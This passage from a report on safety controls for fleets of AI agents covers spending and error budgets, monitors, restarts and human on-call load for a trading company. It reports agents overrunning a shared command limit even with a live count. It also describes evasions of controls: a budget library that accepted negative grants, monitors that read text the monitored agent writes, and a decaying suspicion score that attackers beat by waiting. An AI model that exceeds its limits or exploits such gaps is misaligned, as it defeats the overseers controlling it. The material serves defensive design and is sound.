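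The proposed remedy, the irreversibility budget, is one shared account for the whole fleet. Before each purchase, software outside the agents reserves a cautious estimate of the possible loss (52% of the price in the simulation) and refuses the purchase if the total would exceed the limit. No run exceeded the limit, and actual exposure averaged 48% of it. With a breaker that stopped the fleet only after observing losses, exposure reached 2.2 times the limit when the breaker's information was late by the length of the burst.

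The shared account also stops useful work. Only 14% of the purchases proposed during the burst went through, and once the budget was gone, ordinary purchases had to wait until the next day. One faulty group of agents could also use up the budget for every group. Giving each group a smaller budget within the total raised the share of work completed by a group without the fault from 48% to 89%.

The protection also depends on estimating the losses correctly. When the software reserved only half as much, the fleet exceeded its limit in 32% of runs. When the alert that set off the buying also lowered the recoverable share from 75% to 25%, the fleet exceeded its limit in 59% of runs, although the account showed no problem. This could easily happen to a company that buys the same goods as all its competitors, because they would all try to resell at the same time.

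Real agents also fail to keep to a shared limit on their own. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) tested a team of three agents on a software task with a shared limit of 20 command runs. The team exceeded the limit in all five trials, using 57 to 72 runs. When the agents could see a live count, the median fell from 70 runs to 29, but they still went over in four of five trials. When the harness refused the twenty-first run, every trial stopped at 20, and the average progress score was about the same. Giving two of the agents fixed shares of 14 and 6 runs also prevented every overrun.

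Five trials with one model on one task are too few to estimate how often teams overspend, but they show that knowing the limit was not enough to keep these agents within it. Heng had first tried a guard that made no difference, because it counted entries in an internal ledger while the limit applied to commands. The trading company could repeat this mistake by limiting the number of payments when the danger is their total value.

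The software that divides a budget can have faults. *Concordat* (2026) describes a library that deducts whatever a parent agent gives a sub-agent from the parent's allowance. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent could increase its own allowance by giving one to a sub-agent. The developers fixed the fault in the next version, but it is a good reason to test a limit by trying to get around it.

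### Giving agents less freedom as errors accumulate

An error budget sets how many mistakes a fleet may make before it loses some of its freedom to act alone. Telukunta and colleagues adapt the idea from the operation of large websites. If *s* is the target success rate and *N* the number of decisions in a period, the budget is

*B* = (1 − *s*) × *N*

Suppose the trading company's agents handle 200 tasks a day and normally get 97% right, and the company sets a target of 95%. In a 30-day month they handle 6,000 tasks, so *B* is 300 errors. They normally make six errors a day, which uses 180 of the 300.

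Telukunta and colleagues require only that an agent's autonomy never increases as the remaining budget falls, and let the operator choose the steps. The company could require approval for every order and payment when fewer than 100 errors remain in the budget, and let agents only prepare drafts when none remain. In a normal month, the company would reach neither threshold. If the success rate fell to 90%, agents would need approval after ten days and could only prepare drafts after fifteen.

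The rule is useful because all three classes draw on the same budget. Telukunta and colleagues count cost overruns, actions outside an agent's task and policy breaches alongside ordinary failures. Their studies classify past failures, existing tools and public deployments, but do not test whether the rule reduces harm.

The company also has to find the errors, which it could do by checking 20 of its 200 daily tasks and counting each error as ten. Over ten days, it would find about six errors at a success rate of 97% and about 20 at 90%, which is usually enough to tell the two rates apart. A theft that nobody notices doesn't count against the budget. *6G* (2026), which outlines similar controls for mobile networks, lists the lack of an agreed measure of decision quality as a remaining problem.

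An error budget is also a poor control for rare, serious mistakes. It would count a $20,000 payment to a fraudster as one error, the same as a misspelt name. The company should stop all automatic payments after a single unauthorised one, however much of the budget is left.

### When controls work against each other

Pinning software versions protects the fleet from bad updates but also leaves known flaws unfixed. A one-day delay on updates would have kept out the backdoored version of LiteLLM, but the same delay on a security fix would give attackers an extra day to exploit the flaw. The company can decide how long to wait based on who can reach the faulty software. A fix for the program that reads mail should go to a test agent immediately, while one for a tool that handles only warehouse records can wait a day. Backups need the fix too, or restoring one will bring the flaw back. Nagaraj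 and Lee list the time since models and software packages were last reviewed among the factors that raise a fleet's risk, so every pinned version should have a review date.

Monitoring with a second model costs money and exposes that model to hostile text. If a monitor read the same 20,000 tokens as each of the company's 960 daily heartbeats, it would double their cost from about $77 to $154 a day. Checking 200 risky requests would cost about $16.

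Li and colleagues tested the monitors built into Claude Code and Codex CLI. When the monitoring model returned damaged answers or none, both programs blocked the action after one to three minutes of retries. Blocking is the safe response for a payment, but it also means an outage at the model provider can halt the fleet. Both monitors read text written by the agent they monitor, so an attacker who controls the agent can also write to the monitor. Li and colleagues did not test whether such text could fool the monitors. A monitor should have no tools of its own, and its approval should never override a fixed limit.

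Automatic restarts keep a fleet available, but they can repeat the loop that caused the failure. If the counters that limit the agent reset to zero, each restart also gives it a new allowance. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, describe a control system for agents that stores its counters where neither a restart nor a restored backup can lower them. Podala Narasimha adds a breaker that halts repairs when repeated attempts on the same object fail or when a change does not improve the problem that prompted it. For example, if two restarts leave the same order unprocessed, the company's software could set that order aside and let the agent continue with the rest.

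A suspicion about an agent can also expire too soon. Wu and colleagues gave a suspicious event a risk score of 0.8, reduced the score by 30% after each quiet round and blocked sensitive actions while it was at least 0.5. After one quiet round, the block held in every case. After two, the score had fallen to 0.39 and 97% of attacks succeeded, so an attacker could get past the block by waiting. When scores never fell, all the attacks failed. But the system had no way for a person to clear an agent, and in a separate test where scores never fell, it never completed a full set of tasks.

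A halt therefore needs someone who can end it. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) treats human attention as a budget alongside money and risk. Suppose the company's on-call employee can spend two hours a night on halts and each takes 15 minutes. The employee can handle eight halts a night, but 20 agents that each halt every other night will produce ten on average. The load may also rise faster than the number of agents, because 20 agents form 190 pairs that can affect each other and 40 form 780.

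The company should decide in advance what happens when nobody answers. Price comparisons can stop until morning, and payments should stay blocked. Stopping an agent that watches for cancelled orders is riskier, because a missed cancellation could leave the company with a $10,000 order it doesn't need. An ordinary program could take over by checking for cancellation notices from known suppliers and calling the on-call employee when it finds one.

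### An order of installation for the trading company

The company can't install everything at once, so the following order starts with quick measures against fast or permanent losses and leaves the controls that need months of data until later.

| Step | Why at this point | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Set a hard monthly cap and daily limits, and switch off automatic top-ups | It takes little work and ends the fastest losses | Up to $300 a day in wasted tokens, charges outside the token limit, theft and bad payments |
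| 2. Give each agent its own keys, and practise stopping one | Later controls depend on telling the agents apart | An agent can do harm until someone notices |
| 3. Divide the jobs, remove unneeded permissions and set one payment limit for the whole fleet | The company may never recover stolen data or money | Up to $2,000 a night in wrong payments to existing suppliers, and misleading messages |
| 4. Send logs to storage the agents can't change | Nobody can record last month's events afterwards | The logs may reveal harm only after it has happened |
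| 5. Save the approved configuration and practise restoring it | The copy has to come from a time when the agents worked well | The copy may contain outdated skills, and a restore can't undo outside actions |
| 6. Add expiry dates, nightly comparisons and reference tasks | The comparisons need the saved configuration | A five-point decline may take a month to show |
| 7. Add the error budget, then filters and monitoring models where the logs show a need | These need error counts and add costs of their own | Errors nobody finds, and attacks that pass every check |

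The strongest objection to setting spending caps before restricting permissions is that a stolen customer file can do more lasting damage than a token bill. A company starting a new fleet can avoid this conflict by connecting the payment account and customer files only after step 3. If the fleet is already running, the company should first remove the agents' ability to pay new accounts and export customer data, then set the caps the same day.

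Each step should end with an attempt to break the new control. The company can try to exceed a spending cap on a spare project, ask an agent to pay an unknown account in a test system, and check whether a stopped agent's program has ended. It should repeat these tests after major updates, because the controls can degrade too. Podala Narasimha warns that a layered defence produces many separate rules that can become inconsistent with each other. The nightly comparison should therefore cover limits and permission rules as well as the agents' instructions.

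Even with all seven steps in place, an agent can make a bad decision that every rule allows. It might order the wrong size from a regular supplier for $400, and no limit, filter or file comparison would catch the error. The company can find such mistakes by checking deliveries against what its customers ordered, as it would if a person had placed the order.
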